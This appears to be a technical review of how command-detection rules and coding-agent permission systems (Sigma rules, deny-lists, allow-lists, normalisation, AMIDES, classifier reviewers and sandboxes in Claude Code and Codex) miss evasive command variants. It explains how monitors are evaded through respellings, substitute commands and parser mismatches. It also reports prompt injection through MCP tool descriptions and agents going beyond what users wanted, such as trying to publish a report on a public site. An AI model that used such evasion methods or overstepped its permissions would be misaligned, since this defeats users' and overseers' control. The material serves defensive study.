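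*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) provides evidence that a technique is too large a unit for measuring coverage. It compares several rounds of tests of commercial monitoring products and finds that the visibility of the same technique differed greatly between rounds. The paper attributes this to the different procedures that can carry out one technique, and recommends a smaller unit, such as a general description of each implementation.

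Counting techniques can show which ones have no rule at all. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses this method to evaluate automatically written rules, comparing the techniques named in a report about an attack with those named in the rules. A team can find these gaps without running any commands, but it still has to test the rules that exist.

### What published tests have found

The 292 Sigma rules that Uetz and colleagues tried to get past were all the rules for newly started Windows programs in the public collection on 4 February 2021. Besides the misses already reported, the full results include 12 broken rules:

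| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| Fully evaded: the same action, with no match | 110 |
| Partly evaded: misses for at least one of the rule's alternatives, but not all | 19 |
| Unresolved: a miss seemed possible, but the researchers couldn't confirm one | 51 |
| Broken: the rule didn't detect what its author intended | 12 |
| Remaining rules, by subtraction | 100 |

Of the 280 rules that weren't broken, 129 (46%) had a confirmed miss. If all 51 unresolved rules could also miss, the figure would be 64%. The researchers examined every rule of this type, so the uncertainty comes less from random sampling than from how much time they could spend on each rule and whether they could obtain the software it was about. For many of the unresolved rules, that software was malware.

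In terms of the three measures, this counts rules that fail the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the collection has 54% coverage. The 12 broken rules have a simpler problem. They failed on the activity they were written for, which one stored example of the ordinary form would have exposed.

The result describes the Sigma collection as it was more than five years ago. Maintainers have changed many rules since then, and they fixed four of the broken ones because of the researchers' feedback. Uetz and colleagues argue that misses are inherent in this kind of detection, not specific to Sigma. The limits described in the previous section support that argument, but they don't show what share of today's rules have easily found gaps.

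*Catch Me If You Can* (2026) criticises earlier tests for being manual, covering few rules, and relying on disguises that a program can easily reverse. It automates the search for equivalent commands with a generator that produces substitutes, which have the same effect but use different utilities. The five kinds of change used by Uetz and colleagues did not include substitutes.

Shoaib and colleagues adapted 11 published transformations to web requests and applied each one to ten attacks. Their own rules detected 105 of the 110 variants, or 95%. If the variants were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 90% to 98%, but they come from only ten attacks, so the real uncertainty is greater. None of the transformations changed the requested resource or the request method, and the test didn't include shell commands. The result is encouraging for respellings of that kind, but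 it doesn't cover substitutes or variants that combine several transformations.

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) studied 1,709 deny-lists for AI agents. They found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked a given file operation left another way to perform it, depending on the operation.

King and colleagues tested pattern rules on another kind of text, the tool descriptions that servers supply under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Agents often use this standard to access outside tools, and each server provides a list of its tools with descriptions. The researchers ran a scanner with ten bundled sets of YARA rules on the lists from 1,871 sessions. In 731 of these sessions, a tampered server had carried out an attack with a confirmed effect. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731, a detection rate of 15.9%.

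The scanner also flagged 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions, so a flag carried almost no information about whether an attack had happened. This comparison slightly understates the scanner's accuracy, because the 1,140 sessions include some in which a tampered server was present but the agent never used the tampered tool. A flag on such a session counts as a false alarm, even though the tool list may have contained malicious text.

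The misses have two causes. Some tool descriptions contained malicious instructions worded differently from the phrases in the rules. Other attacks changed only what the server did and left its list of tools byte-for-byte identical to the original. Of the 82 attack designs, 52 were of this second kind, so even a perfect set of patterns for the list could recognise at most 30 designs, or 37%. The researchers report this split by design, not by session, so we can't tell from it how many of the 615 misses had each cause. They also wrote the attacks themselves, so the proportions may differ in real attacks.

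A test of command rules should separate these causes as well. If a rule on the argument list misses `sort --rev -u names.txt`, a wider pattern can fix it. If a rule looks for the filename and misses `sort < names.txt`, no pattern will help, because the filename isn't in the argument list. Overall coverage is the share of variants that leave a trace in the argument list, multiplied by the share of those variants that the rules match. Better patterns can raise only the second share.

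An attack that leaves no trace in one record may still appear in another. In the same test, a language model trained on system-call records caught 602 of the 615 sessions that the scanner missed. Its training data included other examples from the same attack families, which made the test easier than one with a whole family held out. Still, the result shows that most of the attacks absent from the tool lists were visible in the system-call records once the tools ran.

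## Repairing gaps: wider patterns, normalisation and learned detectors

Once a test shows which variants a rule set misses, the rule writer can try to catch more of them by widening the patterns, rewriting each command into a standard form before matching, or adding a detector that has learned from the rules. All three work better on alternative spellings of a command than on substitute commands that have the same effect.

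### Wider patterns and their false alarms

Some patterns can be widened with almost no new false positives. If a rule matches `sort -r names.txt`, its author can add `--reverse` and its five abbreviations without matching any command that does something else. Removing the option from the pattern would also match all these forms, but the rule would then match every plain `sort names.txt`.

Whether a looser rule is worth having depends on how rare malicious commands are. Suppose a company's computers run 10 million commands a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the security team is choosing between two rule sets:

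| | Narrow rules | Wide rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 80% |
| False alarms, as a share of harmless commands | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Malicious commands detected per day | 5 | 8 |
| False alarms per day | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Alarms that are true | 1 in 201 | 1 in 1,251 |

The wide rules add 3 detections and about 9,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs one minute to dismiss each false alarm, dismissing them all takes about 150 hours a day, the work of about 19 full-time analysts.

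The general formula for the share of alarms that are true is

*C* × *b* / (*C* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

where *C* is the coverage, *f* is the share of harmless commands that trigger an alarm, and *b* is the share of commands that are malicious, here one in a million. Coverage can at most double from 50%, but *f* can easily grow tenfold or more. For half of the alarms to be true at 80% coverage, the rules could raise only eight false alarms among the day's 10 million commands.

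Dhananjeyan and Kumaran credit this argument to Axelsson, and cite measurements from a security operations centre, the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them came from true attacks. If that share held every day, that was between 2 and 13 alerts a day. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. More precise patterns can't remove such alerts if the legitimate and malicious commands have the same text.

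The same widening can cause little disruption in other settings. A coding agent that runs 500 harmless commands a day would trigger one unnecessary prompt every two days at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which most users would probably tolerate.

An older test shows how much a few wide patterns can cover. In *Identification of Flaws in the Design of Signatures for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Agarwal and Hussain (2018) examined 83 SQL injection signatures from PHPIDS, a tool that screens requests to websites. SQL injection slips database commands into a website's input. They wrote five test inputs for each signature, 415 in total. The ten signatures that matched the most inputs together caught 386 of the inputs, and the other 73 together caught 384.

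Agarwal and Hussain picked the ten signatures by their results on the same inputs, so those results overstate how well the ten work. But only 50 of the inputs were written for those ten, so at least 336 of their matches were on inputs written for other signatures. The ten still missed 29 inputs that the specific signatures caught. Some of the missed inputs used operators that a general signature had left out, and others belonged to a class of attack that had no general signature.

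The study didn't measure false alarms. Its authors argued that general signatures would produce more of them, because some looked for little more than words such as "select" and "create", which also appear in ordinary writing. As an example of careless loosening, they noted that a pattern for the operator `or` matches "projector" and "actor" if it ignores the neighbouring characters.

Agarwal and Hussain call a signature incomplete if it includes some but not all of a set of interchangeable operators. A script can check for this once someone has listed the sets. For example, it could flag a `sort` rule that contains `-r` and `--reverse` but not `--rev`. This check finds ways to widen a rule that have almost no drawbacks, but a person still has to judge changes with significant drawbacks.

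### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

When a wide rule raises too many alarms, its maintainers usually add exclusions, which remove some of its coverage. As described earlier, maintainers of the public Sigma collection added exclusions far more often than they removed them. The August 2026 study by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also found that, of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The growth of the collection doesn't explain this, because the net number of exclusions added per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

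When maintainers removed an exclusion, they did so within a year in 76% of cases. The researchers suggest that people review a rule because it has fired, so once an exclusion stops the rule from firing on some activity, nobody has a reason to look at the exclusion again. Exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the only one for its ATT&CK technique, and 63 of 71 such exclusions were still in force.

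Reviewers can easily overlook a new exclusion. In 31% of cases, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, such as a second account name next to `backup` in the earlier Sigma example. This leaves the number of tests in the rule and its final condition unchanged, so a tool that compares only the structure of the two versions finds no difference. A stored command that the rule should match can expose the change, but only if the new exclusion applies to it.

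Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used a program to detect these changes. One of them checked a sample by hand and confirmed about 83% of the changes in it that the program had classed as narrowing. The figures describe a public collection of rules, not one company's private rules, although companies that download the collection inherit its exclusions.

In the study, about 12% of the exclusions based on file paths cover a broad set of files and apply to any process whose user picks a suitable name. The study suggests reviewing these first if a team has limited time. Another 18% name one specific file in a protected location, and the team can leave them alone.

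### Adapting rules automatically

A team can write more rules for related behaviour instead of loosening one rule. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, October 2026) describes ARMS, a system that does this automatically.

ARMS starts with a Sigma rule and the ATT&CK technique named in its tags. It then looks for related techniques that share a parent in ATT&CK, have a similar description, or require the same conditions on the machine. A language model discards techniques that don't apply to the organisation, such as macOS techniques when it has no Macs. For each remaining technique, ARMS searches Atomic Red Team, a public collection of scripted attack tests, for the test closest to the original rule. A language model then uses the command behind the original rule and the command for the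 new technique to write a Sigma rule for the new technique.

ARMS produced 168 to 179 new rules from 50 rules in the public Sigma collection, depending on the language model. A security practitioner and a language model judged the results and counted 88.8% to 95.9% as valid adaptations. GPT-4o without the rest of ARMS produced 93 rules, of which 54.8% were valid and about a third repeated the original. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model working alone might do better.

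The researchers also ran simulated attacks on a Windows 10 machine. For each language model, between 49 and 55 of the new rules applied to that setup, and at least 94.1% of those detected the intended behaviour. The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower figure of about 92%.

This test shows that most of the rules detect the behaviour they describe, but it doesn't measure what share of that behaviour's variants they match. The evaluation also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because ARMS more than triples the number of rules. Many of the new rules may detect commands with a different effect from those the original rule targets. In one of the paper's examples, a rule about listing user accounts leads to techniques for listing running processes and permission groups. An intruder may want all of these, but listing processes doesn't provide the list of accounts.

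Searching more widely for related techniques soon stops helping. Lowering the required similarity between descriptions from 0.75 to 0.60 led ARMS to write 25 more rules, but the number of valid ones stayed at 154. ARMS also can't adapt a rule to a technique that is missing from the catalogues it uses. The ARMS paper recommends that engineers review uncertain rules before deployment, at least at first.

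### Rewriting commands into a standard form

Normalisation simplifies the commands and leaves the rules unchanged. The table shows the usual steps applied to the first part of a harmless compound command.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Submitted text | `timeout 30 so\rt names.txt --rev -u && date` |
| Parse the text and split it at `&&` | `timeout 30 so\rt names.txt --rev -u`, with `date` as a separate command |
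| Remove quoting | `timeout`, `30`, `sort`, `names.txt`, `--rev`, `-u` |
| Strip the wrapper | `sort`, `names.txt`, `--rev`, `-u` |
| Standardise the options | `sort`, `--reverse`, `--unique`, `names.txt` |

A program has to parse a command line before splitting it. In `echo "salt && pepper"`, the `&&` is inside quotation marks, so it is part of the text to print. A program that split the line at every `&&` would treat `pepper"` as a second command.

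A wrapper is a program that runs another command. Here `timeout` runs `sort` and stops it if it takes longer than 30 seconds. Without the stripping step, a rule for commands that begin with `sort` would miss this one.

The last step replaces short and abbreviated options with their full names, separates bundled options such as `-ru`, and puts the options in a fixed order before the filename. It needs a table of each program's options.

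Under the assumptions used earlier, `sort -r -u names.txt` has 2,441,216 spellings. Removing quoting reduces them to 298 argument lists, and standardising the options reduces those to 1, so a single exact rule covers every spelling counted. Stripping wrappers lets the same rule match wrapped commands, which the count didn't include.

Normalisation doesn't merge different commands that do the same thing. It reduces the 1,835,008 spellings of `sort -r names.txt | uniq` to 14 and then to a single standard form, but that form still differs from the one for `sort -r -u names.txt` and needs its own rule. No normaliser can reduce every set of equivalent Python scripts to one form, because comparing those forms would then reveal whether any two scripts were equivalent, which is impossible to decide in general.

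The main drawback is having to maintain the option tables. Each command needs its own table because the same option can have different meanings. For example, `-r` reverses the order in `sort` but makes `cp` copy directories with their contents. A table can also become outdated. If a future version of `sort` added an option called `--repeat`, `--re` would become ambiguous and no longer stand for `--reverse`.

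A normaliser can also merge commands that do different things. Agarwal and Hussain list lower-casing among the useful steps for database queries, but it would be wrong for `sort`, where `-r` reverses the sort order and `-R` puts the lines in random order. Moving options to the front can also change what a command does, because with POSIXLY_CORRECT set, `sort names.txt -r` treats `-r` as the name of a second file. Such a mistake may cause a false alarm in a deny-list, but in an allow-list it can approve a command that nobody intended to allow.

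### What Claude Code and Codex normalise

The two coding agents discussed earlier both split compound commands but differ in how much of the shell language they analyse. The table summarises Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation.

| Part of the command | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands in one text | splits at `&&`, `\|\|`, `;`, `&`, pipes and line breaks | splits at `&&`, `\|\|`, `;` and pipes if the script contains only plain words |
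| Wrappers | strips a fixed list that includes `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup` | looks inside `bash -c` and its equivalents in other shells |
| A variable set first, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | deny and ask rules skip over it, but allow rules do so only for variables on a built-in list | doesn't split the script |
| Redirections | checks the file against the user's rules for reading and editing files | doesn't split the script |

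Claude Code treats allow rules more strictly than deny rules because a variable can change what a program does. For example, `LC_ALL=C sort names.txt` sorts by byte values, which can give a different order from `sort names.txt`. A deny rule that ignores a variable may block too much, but an allow rule that did so might approve a command whose effect the variable has changed.

Neither company describes a step that standardises the order of options in shell commands, and OpenAI's `gh pr view` example depends on that order. For PowerShell, Claude Code maps common aliases to one name, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a directory, also matches `gci`, `ls` and `dir`, in upper or lower case.

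Claude Code can also catch some substitutes, because its file rules are based on the file being accessed, not the program used. A rule that denies reading `notes.txt` applies to input redirections and to the file commands that Claude Code recognises, including `cat`, `head` and `tail`. It covers `cat notes.txt`, `tail -n +1 notes.txt` and `sort < notes.txt`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

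The agents differ in how they handle text they can't analyse. If Claude Code can't parse part of a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only and asks the user to approve it. In Manual mode, it also prompts for every command longer than 10,000 characters. An unfinished command such as `npm test &&` counts as unparseable, so an allow rule for `npm` doesn't approve it.

When a script contains redirections, substitutions, variables, wildcards or control flow such as loops, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to `bash`, with the script as one argument, and applies the rules to that call. An allow rule for `sort` therefore can't approve `sort *.txt`, even though the command is harmless. This is less convenient, but Codex's parser has to handle a much smaller part of the shell's language correctly.

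In any system with a deny-list, how the software handles text it can't parse matters as much as the parser. If it runs whatever it can't analyse, any command too complicated to analyse avoids every rule. If it refuses or asks first, a gap in the parser causes an unnecessary refusal or prompt, so the maintainers can at least see that the gap exists.

### When the checker and the shell disagree

A more dangerous failure occurs when the checker parses a command successfully but interprets it differently from the shell. Suppose a directory contains `names.txt` and a file named `-r`. A checker that doesn't expand the asterisk finds no options in `sort *`. But the shell replaces the asterisk with the filenames before starting `sort`, which then treats `-r` as the option to reverse the order.

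Here the only consequence is a reversed list, but other programs have options that write or delete files. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running `sort`, `find` and similar programs with an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could expand to an option. It runs `ls *.ts` without a prompt because every `ls` option is read-only.

Shells also differ in how they interpret the same command. If the variable `files` contains `names.txt todo.txt`, the command `sort $files` gives `sort` two filenames in Bash. In zsh, another common shell, it normally gives `sort` one filename that contains a space. A checker written for Bash would therefore be wrong about this command if the agent ran it in zsh.

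Such differences have caused real vulnerabilities. *CARE* cites one in Claude Code's check for read-only commands. Attackers could exploit that vulnerability reliably only by getting untrusted content into the model's context.

When there is a mismatch, the checker still reports a normal result and logs a harmless command. One way to find mismatches is to run the checker and the real shell on the same harmless commands, replacing `sort` with a test program that prints its arguments. Any difference between the two argument lists is a bug. Another precaution is to start the program directly with the argument list the checker approved, instead of passing the original text to a shell. This only works for commands that don't need the shell's features.

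Rules that run on logs avoid much of the problem because the real shell has already parsed the command. On Linux, a record of the argument list omits the backslash in `so\rt` and includes values the shell computed at run time.

Uetz and colleagues explain that the operating system needs a program's name in plain form to start it, and the program must be able to parse its arguments. The record can therefore still contain variations that the program accepts, such as `--rev` for `--reverse`, but not disguises that only the shell understands.

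Detectors that normalise commands still have to balance detections against false alarms. *CARE*, a command checker from July 2026, normalises each command before scoring it. In a test of 549 commands, it detected 75.91% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 0.91% of the safe ones. At that rate, checking 10 million safe commands a day would produce about 91,000 false alarms daily.

### Detectors that learn from the rules

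A person who knows a rule can often recognise a respelled command at a glance because most of its words remain. AMIDES, the open-source detector that Uetz and colleagues built after studying Sigma rules, automates this judgement. It runs alongside an organisation's existing rules and raises an alert when a command resembles them more than it resembles the organisation's harmless activity.

Training a classifier normally requires many examples of attacks, which are hard to collect and soon out of date. AMIDES extracts the strings that each rule searches for in the command line, leaving out those in exclusions, and uses them in place of attack examples. It takes its harmless examples from command lines in the organisation's recent logs.

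AMIDES then turns each text into a list of numbers. It deletes quotation marks and a few other characters that people use to disguise commands, then splits the text into terms at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore. It also drops long numbers and very long strings, which are often timestamps or identifiers. Each remaining term gets a weight. In the basic version of this method, the weight of a term that occurs in *d* of *N* texts is log(*N*/*d*) multiplied by the number of times it occurs in the current text. A term found in every text therefore has a weight of zero, and rare terms count most.

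Suppose a rule searches for `sort --reverse names.txt`. Its terms are `sort`, `reverse`, `names` and `txt`. The command `sort names.txt "--reverse"` contains the same four terms, and it gets the same numbers because the order of terms doesn't matter. The command `sort --rev names.txt` shares three of the four. A Python script that sorts the file might share only `names` and `txt`.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the rules from the harmless commands with the widest margin. AMIDES scores each new command by its position relative to this boundary and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

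An alert from an ordinary rule has a title and description that help an analyst work out what happened. To give analysts similar context, AMIDES trains a separate classifier for each rule and lists the ten rules that an alert most resembles. In the test, the evaded rule ranked first for 63% of the detected evasions and in the top ten for 95%.

The test used the four weeks of records mentioned earlier, which cover more than 50,000 users and date from May 2022. Fraunhofer, the research organisation whose staff developed AMIDES, says they came from a German government agency. The researchers used the first two weeks for training, then tested AMIDES on about 74 million harmless records from the other two weeks and on the 512 variants they had written to get past Sigma rules. At its default setting, AMIDES detected 358 of the 512 variants, or 70%, and raised no false alerts.

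Training AMIDES on rules worked about as well as training it on recorded attack commands that had triggered those rules, with a detection rate of about 70% in both cases. AMIDES was also fast enough for a large network. Training took about 42 minutes on a 40-core server, so an organisation could retrain it every day.

The absence of false alerts in 74 million records is impressive, but the records all came from Windows machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers. Only 266 different program names appeared in the four weeks. Administrators' and software developers' computers run a wider range of commands, some of which resemble attacks, so the same threshold might produce false alerts there.

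Lowering the threshold brings back the problem from the base-rate example. AMIDES could then detect 75% of the variants, but only about one alert in ten would be true. This would add 26 detections and produce roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks. The one-in-ten ratio also depends on the 512 planted variants. If a real network had 10 variants in two weeks, the same threshold would still produce about 3,500 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 400 would be true.

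If undetected attacks are among the supposedly harmless training records, AMIDES learns to treat them as normal. The researchers tested this by moving 10% to 30% of their variants into the training data. Detection fell significantly, although AMIDES still found many of the remaining variants without false alerts. The researchers recommend checking the records by hand before the first training.

A miss by a learned detector is harder to diagnose than a miss by a pattern, because there is no rule to read to find out why the command got a low score. Retraining can also change the result for a command without anyone editing a rule. A team should therefore rerun its stored examples each time it retrains the detector, including those the detector caught before.

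AMIDES can only recognise commands that resemble a rule, and its developers say it isn't meant to detect completely new types of attack. They also say an attacker might lower a command's score by adding terms common in harmless commands. They think this would be difficult because the attacker has only one chance to avoid detection, but they didn't test it.

The 70% figure also applies only to respellings, because the 512 variants included no substitutes. `whoami` and `id -un` have no terms in common, so a rule for one does not help the classifier detect the other. AMIDES might still recognise a substitute if it appears in another rule.

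Suppose the ordinary rules match half of the spellings of an attack and AMIDES detects 70% of the rest, so together they cover 85%. If 40% of the commands with the same effect use substitutes that neither detects, overall coverage is 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%. A perfect detector of spellings would raise it only to 60%.

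## Choosing between deny-lists, allow-lists and limits on effects

Every repair leaves some variants unmatched, so anyone who relies on rules also has to decide what happens to a command that no rule matches. For example, the ten exact rules for `sort -r -u names.txt` match 10 of its 298 argument lists. A deny-list that lets unmatched commands run would allow the other 288, while an allow-list would refuse them or show a prompt. If 97% of the commands that people submit use the ten matched forms, the allow-list interrupts them only about 3% of the time.

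### Which errors do damage

| Command | Deny-list that runs unmatched commands | Allow-list that refuses unmatched commands or sends them for review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, matched | refused | runs |
| Harmful, unmatched | runs | refused or reviewed |
| Harmless, matched | refused | runs |
| Harmless, unmatched | runs | refused or reviewed |

An allow-list lets a harmful command through when one of its entries matches that command, so its author can look for errors by working out what each entry permits. A deny-list lets through any harmful command it fails to match, so its author has to search the unlimited set of commands that aren't on the list.

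When a deny rule misses a harmful command, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the command will usually still cause a prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode, deny rules still block what they match, but almost everything else runs without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode. The `dontAsk` mode refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the user. Anthropic recommends it for automated builds, where nobody is available to answer.

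### Allow rules that permit too much

Allow-lists also have a coverage problem, because many programs do more than their names suggest. Suppose someone allows `sort *` so that an agent can display lists in order. With the `-o` option, `sort` writes its result to a file, so the rule also lets the agent overwrite existing files. `find` searches for files but can also delete them or run other programs. Claude Code therefore doesn't let a prefix rule approve a `find` command that includes one of those actions.

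Some programs exist to run other programs. Anthropic's example is `devbox run`, which runs a command inside a development environment. The rule `devbox run *` permits any command after `run`, so Anthropic advises writing a separate rule, such as `devbox run npm test`, for each inner command. A rule that allows Python with any arguments is just as broad, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can.

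Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. In auto mode, where a model reviews commands, Claude Code ignores allow rules of this kind because they would let commands skip the review. Identifying these rules requires a list of programs that can run arbitrary code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete, and deny-lists have the same weakness.

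Anthropic's example of a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub, `curl http://github.com/ *`, is both too narrow and too broad. Besides the forms described earlier, it misses a short address that redirects to GitHub and an address stored in a variable. It also permits more than downloads, because the final asterisk accepts any further text and `curl` has options that send data. The rule's author wants to control which server `curl` contacts and what it sends, but the pattern only restricts the text of the arguments.

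Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs, and having the agent use WebFetch, a separate tool whose rules check the requested hostname. Because a deny rule doesn't cover every way to start `curl`, Anthropic also recommends restricting network access in the sandbox if commands must not be able to get around the limit.

A narrower allow rule permits less but causes more prompts. Suppose an agent submits 40 `git` commands in a session, and the software prompts for every command that no rule allows. Twenty are forms of `git log`, and eight of them are exactly `git log --oneline`. Another 15 use `git status` or `git diff`, which also only display information, and the last five change files or send them to a server.

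| Allow rules | What they permit | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| `git log --oneline` | one exact command | 32 |
| `git log *` | every form of one subcommand | 20 |
| `git log *`, `git status *`, `git diff *` | every form of three subcommands | 5 |
| `git *` | everything `git` can do, including discarding work | 0 |

Three subcommand rules remove most of the prompts and leave the five that most deserve attention. OpenAI uses rules of this breadth for its own engineers. Besides the `gh` rule described earlier, it allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a cluster of servers.

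However, a subcommand doesn't always show whether a command reads or writes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter setting in which Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. This setting requires approval before Codex runs `git` with options that redirect its output or override its configuration.

Even an exact-match rule constrains only the text of a command. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's files define, so an agent that can edit those files can change what the command does without changing its text.

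### Asking a person

When no rule decides whether a command may run, the software can ask the user. Claude Code's prompt shows the command with a short description. The user knows what they asked for and which files are important, and may recognise a substitute for a blocked command even if no rule lists it. But they can misread a long command, fail to recognise an unfamiliar program, or stop reading the prompts.

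Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

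A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

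Anthropic's classifier, the model that reviews commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. This is well below their overall rate, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may read more carefully on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Still, the gap is large, and the decline during a session is what one would expect if people tire of prompts.

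### Asking a model

Interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode. The software first applies the user's rules, with some exceptions, and then approves read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which lets the action run or blocks it and returns a reason to the agent. Anthropic warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety".

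The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, so text from a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But the classifier may lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search or guessed it.

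Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do rather than how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script. This gives it a chance of catching equivalent malicious commands.

Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history on the server.

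The classifier can also lose an instruction when the software shortens a long conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes only while that message remains in the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. A deny rule stays in force, but it blocks only the forms of a command that it matches.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different work, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and a model graded the sessions.

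OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex. When Codex asks to leave its sandbox, a separate agent decides in the user's place, while the limits on files and the network stay the same. The reviewer doesn't check commands that stay inside the sandbox. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Like the 97% approval rate for people, this figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests were approved. OpenAI tested that with synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained few dangerous situations.

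### Limits that apply to every spelling

A limit on effects doesn't depend on recognising a command. On Linux, the kernel checks a file's permissions whenever a process tries to open it. If the account that runs an agent has no permission to read `notes.txt`, every attempt to read it fails, even from a Python script, which Claude Code's own file rules don't cover.

File permissions are a weak limit if the agent runs under the user's own account, because a file's owner can change its permissions. Running the agent under a separate account avoids this. A sandbox can impose tighter limits on particular processes without a new account.

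Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files a shell command, and any process it starts, can read or write. On Linux, the command has no direct network connection. Its requests go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against the allowed and denied domains.

File and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, a command could read a private key and send it over the network. Without a file limit, it could alter other programs and use them to reach the network. With both in place, the software can let more commands run without asking the user. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

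### How Claude Code and Codex divide the work

Both products combine text rules with a sandbox, but they start from different defaults.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | off until the user or an administrator turns it on | on by default |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | the working directory, a temporary directory and any added directories | the workspace, which includes temporary directories |
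| Network | no domains allowed at first | off |
| What command rules decide | whether a command runs, needs approval or is refused | which commands may run outside the sandbox |

In line with this division, Anthropic says a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command text. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without prompting the user, but it still applies deny rules and rules that require a prompt for specific commands.

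Both products also protect some files inside the writable directories. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the agent's settings, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more access. Codex makes its own configuration directory read-only, along with the directory where `git` keeps its records.

Text rules become critical again wherever a command can leave the sandbox. In Codex, any command that matches an `allow` rule can do so. In Claude Code, the agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A broad rule meant to avoid prompts may therefore also let matching commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting can turn off these retries.

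By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing. Another setting, `failIfUnavailable`, makes Claude Code exit instead.

### When the harm uses access that the task needs

A sandbox can't distinguish good and bad uses of the same permission. An agent that corrects a spelling in `names.txt` needs write access to the file, which would also let it empty the file. An agent that publishes code on GitHub needs to connect to GitHub, where it could also publish a confidential document. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can allow data to leak.

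Reading can be harmful too. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. Users have to list the credentials they want to protect. The software can block access to them or, in some cases, give the command a placeholder instead. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential only in requests to approved servers.

A reviewer, such as a classifier, can help when a decision depends on the purpose of an action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. A sandbox that allowed connections to that site would have let the upload through.

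### Preventing accidents

Here the harmful command comes from an agent that misunderstands its task or does more than the user wanted. The first step is to keep a copy of the work where the agent can't change it, so that mistakes can be undone. The second is to turn on a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the project, which protects everything outside it whatever command the agent runs.

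The user can then allow the subcommands the agent needs every day and add ask or deny rules for irreversible actions that the sandbox still permits, such as sending changes to a server. They should test these rules on commands the agent has written.

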